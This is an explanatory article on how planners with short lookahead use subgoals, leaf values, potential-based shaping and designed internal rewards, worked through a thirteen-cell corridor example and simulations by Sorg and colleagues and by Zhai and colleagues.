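# Subgoals and proxy goals in planners with limited lookahead

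## A planner that sees only a few steps ahead

In artificial intelligence, planning means choosing an action by predicting what would follow from it. Most planners look a fixed number of steps ahead. A chess program simulates a limited number of moves, and a robot controller simulates a short stretch of motion. This works well as long as something good or bad happens within those steps. When every reward is further away, all the available actions score the same, and the planner has no basis for choosing between them unless it assigns value to some nearer states. Researchers in reinforcement learning (machine learning in which agents learn from reward) and in the psychology of animal learning have long studied how intermediate states acquire value and what goes wrong when an agent pursues them for their own sake.

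### States, rewards and values

A state is a description of the situation at one moment, such as a cell in a maze, a position on a board or the joint angles of a robot arm. At each step the agent takes an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, a single number. Rewards are sparse when they are zero in almost every state. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state.

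Agents usually discount later rewards by multiplying each one by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. The sum of the discounted rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, is called the return. According to the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), discounting keeps this sum finite when the interaction never ends, and favours early rewards so that the agent reaches its goal sooner. The value function, V, is the expected return from a state under a given policy. A state that gives no reward can still have a high value if a large reward is one step away.

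A world model predicts what follows from an action. It may be the rules of a game, a physics simulator, or a neural network trained on recorded experience. A planner with lookahead H uses the model to simulate candidate sequences of H actions, adds up the predicted rewards for each, and selects the sequence with the highest total. It then executes only the first action, observes the resulting state, and plans again. Engineers call this loop model predictive control, or MPC, and *Continual Reinforcement Learning by Planning with Online World Models* (2025) defines it this way.

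Replanning limits the damage from bad predictions because the agent never commits to the later steps of a plan. However, it doesn't extend the planner's range. Each new plan still covers only H steps from the agent's current state, and if those steps contain no reward, the planner has no basis for choosing one plan over another.

### Three lengths

Writers use the word "horizon" for at least three quantities:

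- The lookahead, H, is the number of steps the planner simulates before it acts. The engineer sets it.
- The task horizon is the number of steps from the start to the reward. It belongs to the task.
- The effective horizon is the distance beyond which discounting leaves little of a reward. It depends only on γ.

The effective horizon has no single formula, because it depends on the threshold for "little". Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, note that tree-search planners often use 1/(1−γ), which gives 100 steps for γ = 0.99. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) instead uses the number of steps needed to cover all but a fraction ε of the total discount weight, which is log ε / log γ, rounded up. For the same γ and an ε of 1%, that is 459 steps.

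Either the lookahead or the effective horizon set by the discount factor γ can be too short for a task, and it matters which. In Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026), *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, simulated robot tasks take an expert 16 to 53 control steps, while the planner in the main comparisons imagines only five. Raising γ would not help there, because the planner stops simulating before the goal comes into range. In *Challenges to Solving Combinatorially Hard Long-Horizon Deep RL Tasks* (2022), the effective horizon is too short. The tasks run for up to 2,000 steps, and at γ = 0.99 a reward of 1 that is a thousand steps away shrinks to about 0.00004. In exact arithmetic that still beats zero, but a learner that estimates values from noisy samples can easily miss it. Even so, lower discount factors gave better final performance in those experiments, although the true objective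 had no discounting, so a short effective horizon can make training easier even when it misstates the goal.

*Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) uses "effective horizon" in another sense. There it means roughly the number of steps of exhaustive lookahead a task requires when the planner uses random play to evaluate the end of each simulated path. This number measures how hard the task is and is not set by the discount factor γ.

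### Why the lookahead stays short

If distant rewards are the trouble, the obvious remedy is to look further. Two costs stand in the way.

The number of possible futures grows exponentially with the number of steps. With A actions per step there are Aᴴ action sequences of length H, so four actions give about a million sequences at ten steps and about a trillion at twenty. If outcomes are random, there are even more futures, because each action may lead to several next states. *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes* (Kearns, Mansour and Ng, 2001) describes a planner that samples C possible next states for each action, repeats this from every sampled state, assigns a value of zero to the states at the bottom of the tree, and passes averages back up to the root. Its running time does not depend on how many states the environment has, but it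 grows as (AC)ᴴ, and the paper proves that some exponential dependence on the horizon H is unavoidable without further assumptions.

Setting the values at the bottom of the tree to zero is safe only if the tree is deep enough for the rewards below it to be negligible. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, rewards of at most 1 and a tolerated loss of 0.1, the formula for that depth gives 688 levels, which is deeper than anyone builds.

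Many robot planners avoid enumerating every action sequence. The cross-entropy method, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it, draws action sequences at random, scores them in the model, keeps the best ones, shifts the sampling distribution towards them and repeats. This lets the engineer limit the computation, but it relies on some of the sampled sequences scoring better than others. If they all score zero, the choice of "best" sequences is arbitrary and gives the search no direction.

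The other cost comes from the model. To predict five steps ahead, a learned model takes its own output as input four times, so its errors feed later errors. *Predictive but Not Plannable* (2026) gives the standard bound. Let ε be the largest error in a single step, and let L be the largest factor by which the model stretches the gap between two nearby states. At every step the old error grows by at most L and a new ε joins it, so after K steps the error is at most

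ε(1 + L + L² + … + Lᴷ⁻¹).

When ε = 0.01, the bound for L = 1 is 0.05 after five steps and 0.5 after fifty. For L = 1.2, it is 0.07 after five steps and about 455 after fifty, at which point the prediction may be worthless. For L = 0.8, it never passes 0.05.

These are worst cases, and real models differ a good deal. *SmallWorlds* (2025) measured how the errors of several models changed as predictions got longer. MoSim's errors were low at first and then grew exponentially, while those of three other models rose much less. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) reviews the known mitigations and concludes that none removes the problem. Compounding error is a good reason for caution about long predictions, but how far ahead a planner can usefully predict depends on the model and the task.

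Short-sighted planning can also work better when data is scarce. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 small random environments, estimated a model of each from between 5 and 50 short runs, and planned with various discount factors. They always scored the result at γ = 0.99. The best planning discount could be lower than 0.99, and it tended to rise with more data. They attribute this to overfitting. With a longer horizon, more policies can count as optimal, and with little data the planner may select one that fits the errors in its model. They varied γ rather than H, so the result applies to lookahead only by analogy.

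### A corridor with thirteen cells

This example isolates the effect of a short lookahead. A corridor has cells numbered 0 to 12. The agent starts in cell 0 and can move left or right, and a move into the left wall leaves it where it is. Entering cell 12 gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. All other moves give a reward of 0. The planner has a perfect model, a lookahead of 4 moves and a discount factor of γ = 0.99.

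From cell 0, the planner tries all 16 sequences of four moves. None gets past cell 4, so all 16 score zero and the two actions tie. The same holds in every cell up to 7. Only at cell 8 does one sequence, four moves to the right, reach the reward. From then on the planner goes straight there. (The discounting is needed for this. Without it, a planner in cell 10 would be indifferent between going straight and stepping back first, since both plans collect the reward within four moves.)

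Before cell 8, the agent's path depends on how the planner breaks ties. If it always went right, it would succeed by luck, and if it always went left, it would never leave the wall. The natural neutral assumption is that it chooses at random among tied actions, which makes the agent wander. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) use this rule for their depth-limited planner in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*.

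Let d(k) be the average number of steps it takes to get from cell k to cell k+1 for the first time. At the wall half the moves succeed, so d(0) = 2. In any later cell, the agent spends one step and half the time it is done. The other half of the time it has slipped back to k−1 and must make up both cells:

d(k) = 1 + ½[d(k−1) + d(k)], which gives d(k) = d(k−1) + 2.

The averages are therefore 2, 4, 6 and so on, up to 16 for the move from cell 7 to cell 8. They add up to 72, or n(n+1) with n = 8. Four more steps bring the total to 76, compared with 12 for the direct route.

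| Lookahead | Sequences to check per decision | Average steps to the reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 133 |
| 2 | 4 | 112 |
| 4 | 16 | 76 |
| 8 | 256 | 28 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 12 |

Longer corridors take many more steps, because the wandering grows with the square of the distance. With the reward in cell 100 and the lookahead still at 4, the planner takes an average of 9,316 steps.

The model here was already perfect, so better prediction could not have helped. Alrasheed and colleagues report a similar limit in robot tasks. Even when they replaced the learned model with the simulator itself, their planner still did much worse on targets beyond the steps it imagined.

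### Subgoals and proxy goals

If the planner is given two stopping places, cells 4 and 8, it can head for cell 4, then cell 8, then cell 12. Each target is within four moves of the one before, so the planner arrives in 12 steps without ever checking more than 16 sequences at a time. Cells 4 and 8 are subgoals, which are intermediate states that the planner seeks because they lead to the final goal.

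A proxy goal is something the agent pursues for its own sake and that usually, but not always, coincides with the intended goal. In chess, capturing pieces often helps a program win, but a program that pursues captures for their own sake will sometimes take a piece and lose the game. An observer cannot tell from behaviour alone whether captures are a subgoal or a proxy goal until the program faces a position where capturing a piece would not help it win.

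The reason a planner favors an intermediate state matters. One possible reason is the state's learned value. After enough experience, the value of cell 8 is about 0.97, because a reward of 1 arrives on the fourth move from there. Temporal-difference learning updates each state's value from the value of the next, so if someone removes the reward from cell 12, each unrewarded arrival lowers the estimate for cell 11, which in turn lowers the estimate for cell 10, and eventually the value of cell 8 falls to zero. A planner can use such values by adding one at the end of each simulated path. Without them, the only way to capture distant reward is to lengthen H, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes of one well-known planner.

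A designer can instead attach reward to the state. Suppose the agent receives 0.1 every time it enters cell 4. The planner walks to cell 4, then keeps stepping off and back on, because that earns 0.1 every other move and the reward in cell 12 is still out of range. No amount of experience corrects this, since the bonus is real reward and the agent is maximizing exactly the reward it predicts in its simulations. Some other forms of reward shaping, the practice of adding guiding rewards, avoid such loops.

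However, the agent corrects its learned values only while it is still learning. If engineers freeze the value function after training and the world then changes, cell 8 keeps its value of 0.97 and the agent keeps going there, much as if the cell gave a reward.

Sorg and colleagues argue that designers should often give limited agents a reward that differs from the designer's own goal, because a planner that cannot reach the real reward in its simulations may serve the designer better with a substitute. They conjecture that this advantage disappears for an agent without limits.

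### What different kinds of evidence can show

A proof establishes what must happen in every environment that meets its assumptions, but not whether a given agent meets them. In a small simulation, researchers can vary the lookahead and hold everything else fixed, so simulations are good for isolating causes. But researchers also choose the environments, often to make an effect visible, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about other tasks.

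Experiments with animals and people can establish that states preceding a reward become attractive in their own right. But experimenters have to infer values and planning depth from choices or neural recordings, and more than one mechanism may fit the data. In game programs, researchers can measure both search depth and evaluation directly, at a high level of play, but these programs usually search with exact rules. Robot planners that learn their models don't have exact rules, so when one fails, the cause could be wrong predictions or too short a lookahead. Distinguishing the two requires a further test, such as replacing the learned model with a perfect simulator.

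In a hierarchical learner, one level sets subgoals or selects skills for another, while a flat learner chooses every action directly. Comparing the two can show that the extra level helps, but the comparison alone does not show why, since the extra level may improve exploration rather than planning. Studies of subgoal discovery can show that an algorithm finds useful intermediate states without a person pointing them out, at least in the kind of environment tested.

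Researchers can distinguish a subgoal from a proxy goal only by breaking the link between the intermediate state and the final goal and observing what the agent does. Tests under changed conditions do this, but each test covers only one agent and one change. Training studies with language-model agents can show whether intermediate rewards improve results in large current systems. They reveal less about limited lookahead, because a language model has no setting for H that a researcher could read or vary.

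## Proofs about values placed at the edge of the lookahead

A planner can make up for a short lookahead by adding a value for the last state of each simulated path. Short proofs show how accurate these values must be, and when a bonus added along the way has the same effect. The examples again use the thirteen-cell corridor with a lookahead of 4, but now with γ = 0.9 to make the differences between cells easier to see.

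### The truncated return

Suppose a planner simulates a path from the current state s₀ to a state s_H, which lies H steps ahead. It scores the path by the sum

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γᴴ⁻¹r_{H−1}.

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2011), in *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents*, call this the truncated return, because it ignores every reward after step H. If no path of H steps contains a reward, the truncated return is zero on every path, which is why all the actions tied in the corridor's first eight cells.

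A time penalty doesn't break the tie. If every move in the corridor carries a penalty of 1, all 16 paths from cell 0 score −3.44, because all of them are four moves long.

The usual remedy is a function W that gives each state a value. The planner adds γᴴW(s_H) to the truncated return to account for rewards after the last simulated step. The last simulated states are the leaves of the planning tree, and their values under W are the leaf values. If an episode ends before step H, the planner adds nothing because there are no later rewards. The source Sorg and colleagues cite for this method is Claude Shannon's 1950 article on programming a computer to play chess.

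### With optimal values, one step is enough

Let V\*(s) be the highest expected return that any policy can achieve from state s. It satisfies Bellman's equation,

V\*(s) = max over actions of the expected value of [r + γV\*(s′)],

where s′ is the next state. In words, the best total from here is the best combination of one reward and the discounted best total from the next state.

If the leaf values are V\*, then one level above them the planner computes the right-hand side of Bellman's equation, which is V\* again. The same happens at every level up to the root, so the planner compares actions by their true values and picks an optimal one whether H is 1 or 100. This holds because the optimal policies are exactly those that are greedy with respect to V\*, as Efroni, Dalal and colleagues (2018) state in *How to Combine Tree-Search Methods in Reinforcement Learning*. A greedy policy takes the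 action with the highest r + γV\*(s′) in each state.

In the corridor, V\* is 0.478 for cell 4, 0.387 for cell 2 and 0.314 for cell 0. A four-move path from cell 0 scores γ⁴ = 0.656 times the value of the cell where it ends. Paths that end at cells 4, 2 and 0 therefore score 0.314, 0.254 and 0.206, so the planner moves right. It would also move right with a lookahead of one, because moving right scores 0.314, compared with 0.282 for bumping into the wall.

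A designer who knows V\* has already solved the task, but a planner can also benefit from the values of a weaker policy. If the leaf values are the exact values of some policy, however poor, the planner does better than that policy unless the policy was already optimal. In the corridor, even the values of an agent that moves at random are enough for optimal play, because such an agent reaches cell 12 sooner on average from cells nearer to it.

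When H is greater than 1, the guarantee depends on the agent always taking the planner's action. Efroni, Dalal and colleagues showed in *Multiple-Step Greedy Policies in Online and Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (2018) that an agent that sometimes takes its old action instead can do worse than before. In their example, an agent that always hesitates never steps onto a tightrope and earns nothing. The planner recommends stepping on and walking across. An agent that mixes the two policies sometimes steps on, then hesitates and falls. For H = 1, any mixture is at least as good as the old policy.

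### The cost of wrong leaf values

If the model is exact and each leaf value is off by at most ε, an upper bound on the planner's loss (how far its return falls short of the optimum) follows in three steps.

1. One level above the leaves, each action scores r + γW(s′). The reward is exact, so the score is off by at most γε, and so is the highest of these scores. Each further level shrinks the possible error by another factor of γ. At the root, the actions' scores are off by at most γᴴε.
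2. The planner picks a worse action only if that action scores at least as high as the best one. In the worst case it overrates the worse action by γᴴε and underrates the best one by γᴴε, so the choice costs at most 2γᴴε.
3. The agent executes one action and plans again, so it may make such a mistake at every step. The discounted sum of the losses is at most 2γᴴε(1 + γ + γ² + …), which is 2γᴴε/(1−γ).

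At γ = 0.9 the limit is 18ε for a lookahead of one, 11.8ε for H = 5 and 2.4ε for H = 20.

The bound combines two older results. *TD-M(PC)²* (2025) restates the one-step case as a lemma, and *Blending MPC & Value Function Approximation for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proves a version that also allows for errors in the model. The one-step case extends to H steps because a planner with lookahead H acts like a one-step planner whose values have already been updated H−1 times with Bellman's equation. Efroni and colleagues use this identity throughout, and they cite work by Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis from 1995 for this kind of planner.

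Tightening the bound requires further assumptions, as a small change to the corridor shows. The change raises cell 3 from its exact optimal value of 0.430 to 0.455 and lowers cell 4 from 0.478 to 0.453, leaving the other cells at their optimal values. From cell 0, the best-scoring plan is now to bump into the wall once and then take three steps right, ending at cell 3. The planner executes the first action, stays in cell 0, and makes the same plan again, so it never moves. The loss is 0.314, the whole value of cell 0, and the bound for ε = 0.025 is 0.328.

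Replanning causes the trouble here. An agent that carried out all four moves before planning again would reach cell 3 having wasted only one move. Such agents have a smaller bound, with 1−γᴴ in place of 1−γ, because they make one faulty choice every H steps. At γ = 0.9, this bound is 2.9ε for H = 5 and 0.28ε for H = 20. *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (2020) and *TD-M(PC)²* both state the bound with 1−γᴴ, but that version doesn't cover an agent that replans after every action. For the frozen planner it would give 0.095, less than a third of the actual loss.

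These two papers also include a term for errors in the model. Let ε_m be the largest error in the model's next-state probabilities, measured by total variation distance, and let R be the largest possible reward. If the only limit on the leaf values is the largest possible return, R/(1−γ), the model-error term simplifies to 2γRε_m/(1−γ)², which doesn't depend on H. So this bound gives no reason to keep the lookahead short. Any reason has to come from the computation the search needs, or from models whose errors grow faster than this calculation allows.

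### Why the bound is usually loose

If each cell from 0 to 11 now has a leaf value of 0.01 times its number, the values are badly wrong. Cell 11 gets 0.11, but its true value is 1, so ε is 0.89. The bound on the loss is then 11.7, even though no return in this corridor can exceed 1. The planner still walks straight to cell 12 and loses nothing.

The planner does well because these values put the cells in the right order. When no reward is within the lookahead, every path scores γᴴ times its leaf value, so only the ranking of the leaves affects the choice. Any function that increases towards the goal gives the same behaviour, whatever its scale. The bound depends only on the size of the largest error, so it is the same whether or not that error changes the ranking. The frozen planner got stuck because an error of 0.025 changed the ranking of its leaves.

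The sizes of the leaf values matter once a real reward comes within reach, because the planner then weighs them against it. Suppose a designer adds 1 to the optimal value of every cell from 0 to 11. The ranking of those cells is unchanged, but the planner now never finishes. In cell 11 it can collect a reward of 1 by finishing, or score 0.656 × 2 = 1.31 by stepping back and forth and ending where it started. Sizes also matter when outcomes are random, because the planner then averages over several leaves.

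Another reason for small losses applies to problems with continuous actions. *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2024) interprets one-step lookahead as one step of Newton's method applied to Bellman's equation. Newton's method solves an equation by repeatedly replacing a curve with its tangent, and close to the solution, each step leaves an error proportional to the square of the previous error.

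For example, in a one-dimensional control problem, an object at position x moves to x + u, and each step costs x² + u². The lowest possible total cost from x is 1.618x². If a one-step planner uses 2.618x² at the leaf, the coefficient is off by 1, but the resulting policy costs 1.650x², only 0.032x² above the optimum. Reducing the coefficient error tenfold, to 0.1, reduces the excess cost about fiftyfold, to 0.0006x².

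For problems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, *Performance Bounds of Model Predictive Control for Unconstrained and Constrained Linear Quadratic* (2022) derives a bound that depends on the squared leaf error. This bound is tighter than the standard one when the leaf error is small enough or the lookahead is long enough. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, only the choice at the root counts as a Newton step. Each deeper level of the search helps by shrinking the error by a factor of γ.

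### When a bonus is the same as a leaf value

A designer can also guide a planner by adding rewards along the way. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form of bonus that does this without changing which policies are optimal. The designer chooses any function W of the state, called the potential, and adds

γW(s′) − W(s)

to the reward for each move from s to s′. The agent gains when it moves to a state with a sufficiently higher potential and pays when it goes back. This is potential-based shaping.

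Sorg and colleagues proved that such a bonus is equivalent to a leaf value. Over two steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

[γW(s₁) − W(s₀)] + γ[γW(s₂) − W(s₁)] = γ²W(s₂) − W(s₀).

The two terms in W(s₁) cancel. Over H steps every intermediate term cancels too, leaving γᴴW(s_H) − W(s₀). The first term is the leaf value from before. The second depends only on the agent's current state, so it is the same for every path and cannot affect a comparison between them. Any leaf value can therefore be replaced with a potential-based bonus, and vice versa. An approximate planner might still respond differently to the two, but Sorg and colleagues report that the algorithms they studied do not.

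The cancellation also explains why the optimal policies stay the same. If H grows without limit and W is bounded, γᴴW(s_H) shrinks to zero. Only −W(s₀) is left, and it shifts every policy's return by the same amount. With a short lookahead, γᴴW(s_H) remains and can determine which action the planner takes.

So the guarantee protects an agent that can find an optimal policy, but not a planner with a short lookahead. If a designer uses the altered values of cells 3 and 4 as a potential, the planner stays in cell 0, as it did when those values were used at the leaves, even though the optimal policy is still to walk right.

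*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also contains a converse. Any other change to the rewards, except rescaling them all by a positive factor, may make some suboptimal policy look best unless the designer knows more about the environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) later characterised all the reward changes that preserve the optimal policies of a known environment.

The same function can also set an agent's initial value estimates. Many learners keep an estimate of the return for each action in each state, known as a Q-value. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that a learner whose Q-values start at the potential makes the same updates as one that receives the shaping bonus. For such a learner, the bonus is equivalent to an initial estimate that experience can correct.

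### Rewards that depend on the path

Rewards in general can distinguish between paths that leaf values can't. Sorg and colleagues prove this with two two-step paths from state 1 to state 3, one through state 2 and the other through state 4. Neither path earns any real reward. Any leaf value or potential-based bonus gives both paths the same score because they start and end in the same states. An ordinary reward for entering state 2 gives them different scores.

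Whether this extra freedom is useful depends on the planner. If the planner examines every path of length H and computes exact averages, V\* at the leaves already makes it optimal, so no reward function can do better. But practical planners often sample only a few outcomes, which causes errors at every level of the tree. A leaf value can only adjust the end of a path, while a reward can also compensate for errors higher up. Sorg and colleagues tested this with sampling planners such as UCT, and the next section covers their experiments.

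### A bonus the agent can collect repeatedly

A designer who can reward anything can easily reward the wrong thing. In the earlier example, a repeatable bonus at cell 4 trapped the planner, and it stays trapped when we add a second bonus further along. Suppose the planner receives a reward of 0.2 every time it enters cell 4 or cell 8.

From cell 4, going on to cell 8 yields 0.2 on the fourth move, which is worth 0.146 after discounting. Stepping off cell 4 and back on, twice, yields 0.2 on the second and fourth moves, which is worth 0.180 + 0.146 = 0.326. The agent therefore steps off, faces a similar comparison in the neighbouring cell, and steps back, and it keeps moving between these two cells forever.

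Looking further ahead would not help at this bonus size. To a planner with unlimited lookahead, hopping on and off cell 4 forever is worth 0.947, while walking to the end and collecting one more bonus on the way is worth 0.624. Walking to the end becomes the better option for that planner if the bonus is below about 0.12. But no reduction is enough for the planner with a lookahead of 4, and even a bonus of 0.001 keeps the agent at cell 4. The reward in cell 12 is out of range, so the values of both options come only from bonuses and shrink together.

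Potential-based shaping removes the loop. The potential is 0.05 times the cell number, so it is 0.2 in cell 4 and 0.4 in cell 8, except in cell 12, where it is zero because the episode ends there.

| Plan from cell 4 | 0.2 for each entry | Potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Step off and back on, twice | 0.326 | −0.069 |
| Go on to cell 8 | 0.146 | 0.062 |

Stepping left to cell 3 lowers the total by 0.065, and stepping back adds only 0.027 after discounting, so one round trip lowers the total by 0.038. A round trip through cell 5 lowers it by the same amount. The intermediate terms cancel, so the total depends only on the start, the end and the number of steps. A path that returns to its start can never increase the total if the potential there is positive. With this potential, the planner moves right in every cell and arrives in 12 steps.

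Ng and colleagues trace some well-known "bugs" in reward shaping to bonuses that lack this form, and they give methods for building potentials from distances and from subgoals. A distance-based potential is only as good as its distance measure, though. If the direct route is blocked and a planner with a short lookahead has to move away from the goal first, it can stall, as robot planners can too.

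### Paying for each subgoal once

The loop also disappears if the agent can collect each bonus only once. Its state must then record which bonuses it has collected. From cell 4, stepping off and back on now earns nothing, while going on to cell 8 still earns 0.146.

Zhai, Baek and colleagues (2022), in *Computational Benefits of Intermediate Rewards for Goal-Reaching Policy Learning*, analyse rewards of this kind. They assume that actions have deterministic outcomes, that each subgoal occurs at most once per episode, and that all subgoals carry the same reward. They measure computation by the number of sweeps of value iteration, where one sweep updates the value of every state from the values of its neighbours. All values start at zero, so after k sweeps a state's value is the best return available within k steps. An agent that acts greedily on these values behaves like a planner with lookahead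 k+1 and zeros at the leaves, so rewards that reduce the number of sweeps needed also reduce the lookahead needed.

When only the goal gives a reward, the number of sweeps that guarantees success is the full distance from start to goal. If every route must pass through the same subgoals in the same order, it is enough for the number of sweeps to equal the longest gap between consecutive subgoals, counting the start and the goal as endpoints. In a 4 × 4 maze from the paper, this reduces the number from 8 to 3. The agent still takes the shortest route. The proof shows that values rise as the next subgoal gets closer, so it relies on the ranking of states rather than on accurate values. The corridor with one-time bonuses at cells 4 and 8 meets these conditions, and its longest gap is 4, compared with a full distance of 12.

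Most tasks offer several routes with different subgoals. Zhai and colleagues prove that in such tasks the agent goes to the nearest subgoal it can reach directly, provided the goal's reward isn't too large compared with a subgoal's. One sufficient condition is that γ + γʰ is at most 1, where h is the shortest distance between subgoals, and that the goal's reward is less than 1/(1−γʰ) times a subgoal's. At γ = 0.9 this requires subgoals at least 22 steps apart. That is a severe restriction, but it isn't necessary, and agents in their experiments succeeded without meeting it.

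The route can be longer than necessary, because the nearest subgoal may not lie on the shortest one. Zhai and colleagues measured this in a grid world with locked doors, where the agent earns 2 for each key it picks up and each door it opens. The shortest of three routes takes 12 steps, and a longer one with more doors takes 24. They trained agents with Q-learning, which learns action values from experience, and varied the reward at the goal.

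| Training episodes | Average steps, goal pays 10 | Average steps, goal pays 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 24.7 | 22.5 |
| 750 | 22.9 | 19.4 |
| 1,550 | 23.4 | 13.0 |
| 3,150 | 24.0 | 12.2 |

The agents settled on the long route and kept collecting subgoal rewards when the goal reward was small. When it was large, they found the short route, but this took many more episodes than learning to reach the goal. By episode 150, at least 99 of the 100 agents in each group were already reaching the goal.

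A second experiment, in a small Pacman game, compares a one-time reward with a repeatable one. Pacman wins by eating all the food before a ghost catches him. After 1,000 training episodes, agents that earned 1 for each piece of food won 78% of their games, and agents with no intermediate reward won 0.6%. After 2,500 episodes, the agents rewarded for food won 98.4% and those with no intermediate reward won 96.0%. A third group earned 1 for each piece of food and another 1 for every step they survived. They concentrated on dodging the ghost and won only 12.9% of their games after 2,500 episodes.

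Zhai and colleagues recommend keeping repeatable rewards small compared with the final one. This is sound advice for an agent whose values have had time to spread back from the goal, but it can fail when the goal is beyond the lookahead, as it does for the planner stuck at cell 4. They also argue that one-time subgoal rewards are easier to use than potentials, which engineers usually have to approximate with a neural network. But their analysis takes the subgoals as given, and finding the best set of subgoals is a hard computational problem.

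## Simulations that vary how far the planner looks

The proofs start from subgoals, potentials or leaf values that someone has already chosen. A designer who doesn't know what to choose can run the same planner with many different rewards and keep the one that leads to the best behaviour. In a simulation, researchers can repeat this search at each lookahead depth to see where a substitute reward helps.

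### The optimal reward problem

Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, separates two reward functions that most work treats as one. The designer's reward scores the agent's behaviour, and the agent's reward is the one it plans or learns with. The optimal reward problem is to choose the agent's reward so that its behaviour gets the highest expected score from the designer:

R\* = arg max over R of E[U(h) | the agent uses R].

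Here R ranges over a set of candidate rewards, h is the history of a whole run, and U(h) is the designer's score for it. If the candidates include the designer's own reward, R\* does at least as well as that reward. It can do better only if the agent is limited, because an agent without limits already maximises whatever reward it receives.

The idea came from thinking about animals. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues treat evolution as the designer and reproductive success as the score. They argue that animals may find exploration rewarding from birth because it helped their ancestors reproduce.

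### A worm at the end of a corridor

In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg and colleagues placed a simulated bird in a 3 × 3 grid. Walls divide the grid into three corridors that connect on the left and have dead ends on the right. A worm lies at the dead end of one corridor. The bird can move in four directions or eat. When it eats the worm, a new one appears at the dead end of one of the other two corridors, chosen at random. The designer's reward is 1 for each worm eaten and 0 otherwise, and the score is the average reward per step.

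The bird sees its own position and the worm's, and it learns a model by counting what follows each action. It searches every path up to its lookahead with γ = 0.99, assigns a value of zero to the leaves, and breaks ties at random. A lookahead of 8 is always enough, because at worst the worm is six moves away, eating takes one step, and the reward arrives one step later. A bird with that much lookahead eats a worm every 6⅓ steps on average, or about 0.158 worms per step.

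With less lookahead, the bird wanders whenever the worm is out of range. The researchers therefore added a bonus of 1 − 1/c for each action, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took that action in that state. Repeating an action immediately earns 0, after two steps 0.5, and after ten steps 0.9. The bonus drops as soon as the bird collects it, so stepping back and forth soon earns a smaller bonus than going somewhere else. The fixed bonus at cell 4 trapped the corridor planner because it never ran out.

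The agent's reward was a weighted sum of the reward for eating and the bonus. For each lookahead from 0 to 9, Sorg and colleagues searched over the two weights, scoring each candidate over 10,000 steps. They then ran the best reward and the designer's own reward for 200,000 steps each and averaged the results over 200 trials.

The bonus helped a great deal at lookaheads between 0 and 8. It made no difference at 0, where the bird doesn't plan and acts at random, or from 8 on, where the designer's reward already produced optimal behaviour. At some depths in between, a bird with the bonus did as well as or better than a bird that had only the designer's reward but looked two steps further ahead. With five actions, looking two steps further means checking 25 times as many paths.

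The search could always return the designer's reward, so it was unlikely to end with a worse one. The experiment shows how large the gain is and at which lookaheads it occurs. The bonus makes up for leaf values that the planner wasn't given. Optimal leaf values would serve this planner at least as well once its model is accurate, so the experiment doesn't show that rewards are better than leaf values.

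### When the bird cannot see the worm

In a second experiment, the bird sees the worm only when both are on the same cell. The bird's lookahead is now effectively unlimited, but it does not remember which corridors it has checked.

| Agent | Weight on eating | Weight on bonus | Worms per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 0 | 0 | 0.0060 |
| Designer's reward | 1 | 0 | 0.0000086 |
| Best reward found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 0.0745 |
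| Agent that tracks where the worm could be | – | – | 0.1153 |

With the designer's reward, the bird eats fewer than two worms in 200,000 steps, which is far worse than acting at random. Sorg reports that the bird tends to get stuck checking the same place. The best reward gives the bonus almost seven times the weight of eating, and Sorg explains that the bonus has to outweigh the model's false predictions of food nearby.

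Both experiments use nine cells and a bonus that the researchers chose by hand to suit the problem. Each new worm appears in a different corridor, so rewarding the bird for going somewhere else suits this environment. If the food stayed in one place, a strong bonus of this kind would draw the bird away from it, and other rewards for novelty can cause problems too.

Sorg and colleagues ran a small test of whether designed rewards transfer between worlds. They built two more worlds in which the agent's model fails in part of the map. One has a dark room whose two cells look the same, and the other has a fan that blows the agent back. The added reward penalised moves that the model predicted badly. In the fan world, the designer's reward scored 0.0335 per step, a reward tuned in that world scored 0.0806, and a reward tuned in the dark-room world scored 0.0782. The transfer worked, but the solution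 in both worlds was to take the longer route, and Sorg and colleagues call the result preliminary.

### A reward that suits one lifetime

Sorg's thesis also includes a simulation called Fish-or-Bait, in which the agent has limited time to learn. The agent is a Q-learner, so it does not look ahead. The "horizon" in this experiment is the length of the agent's life, which Sorg varied from 1,000 to 50,000 steps.

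The world is a 6 × 6 grid with worms in one corner and fish in another. The designer's reward is 0.04 for eating a worm and 1 for eating a fish. Eating worms is easy to learn because the agent can stay in the worms' corner. To eat a fish, it must pick up a worm, carry it past barriers without eating it, and use it as bait. Sorg searched over rewards for the agent's three hunger levels, which amounts to setting separate rewards for eating a worm, eating a fish and doing neither. He averaged results over 200 runs for each lifetime length.

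| Lifetime in steps | Best reward for a worm | Best reward for a fish | What the agent mostly eats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 12,000 | slightly positive | zero | worms |
| About 12,000 to 25,000 | strongly positive | strongly negative | worms |
| 26,000 and above | strongly negative | strongly positive | fish |

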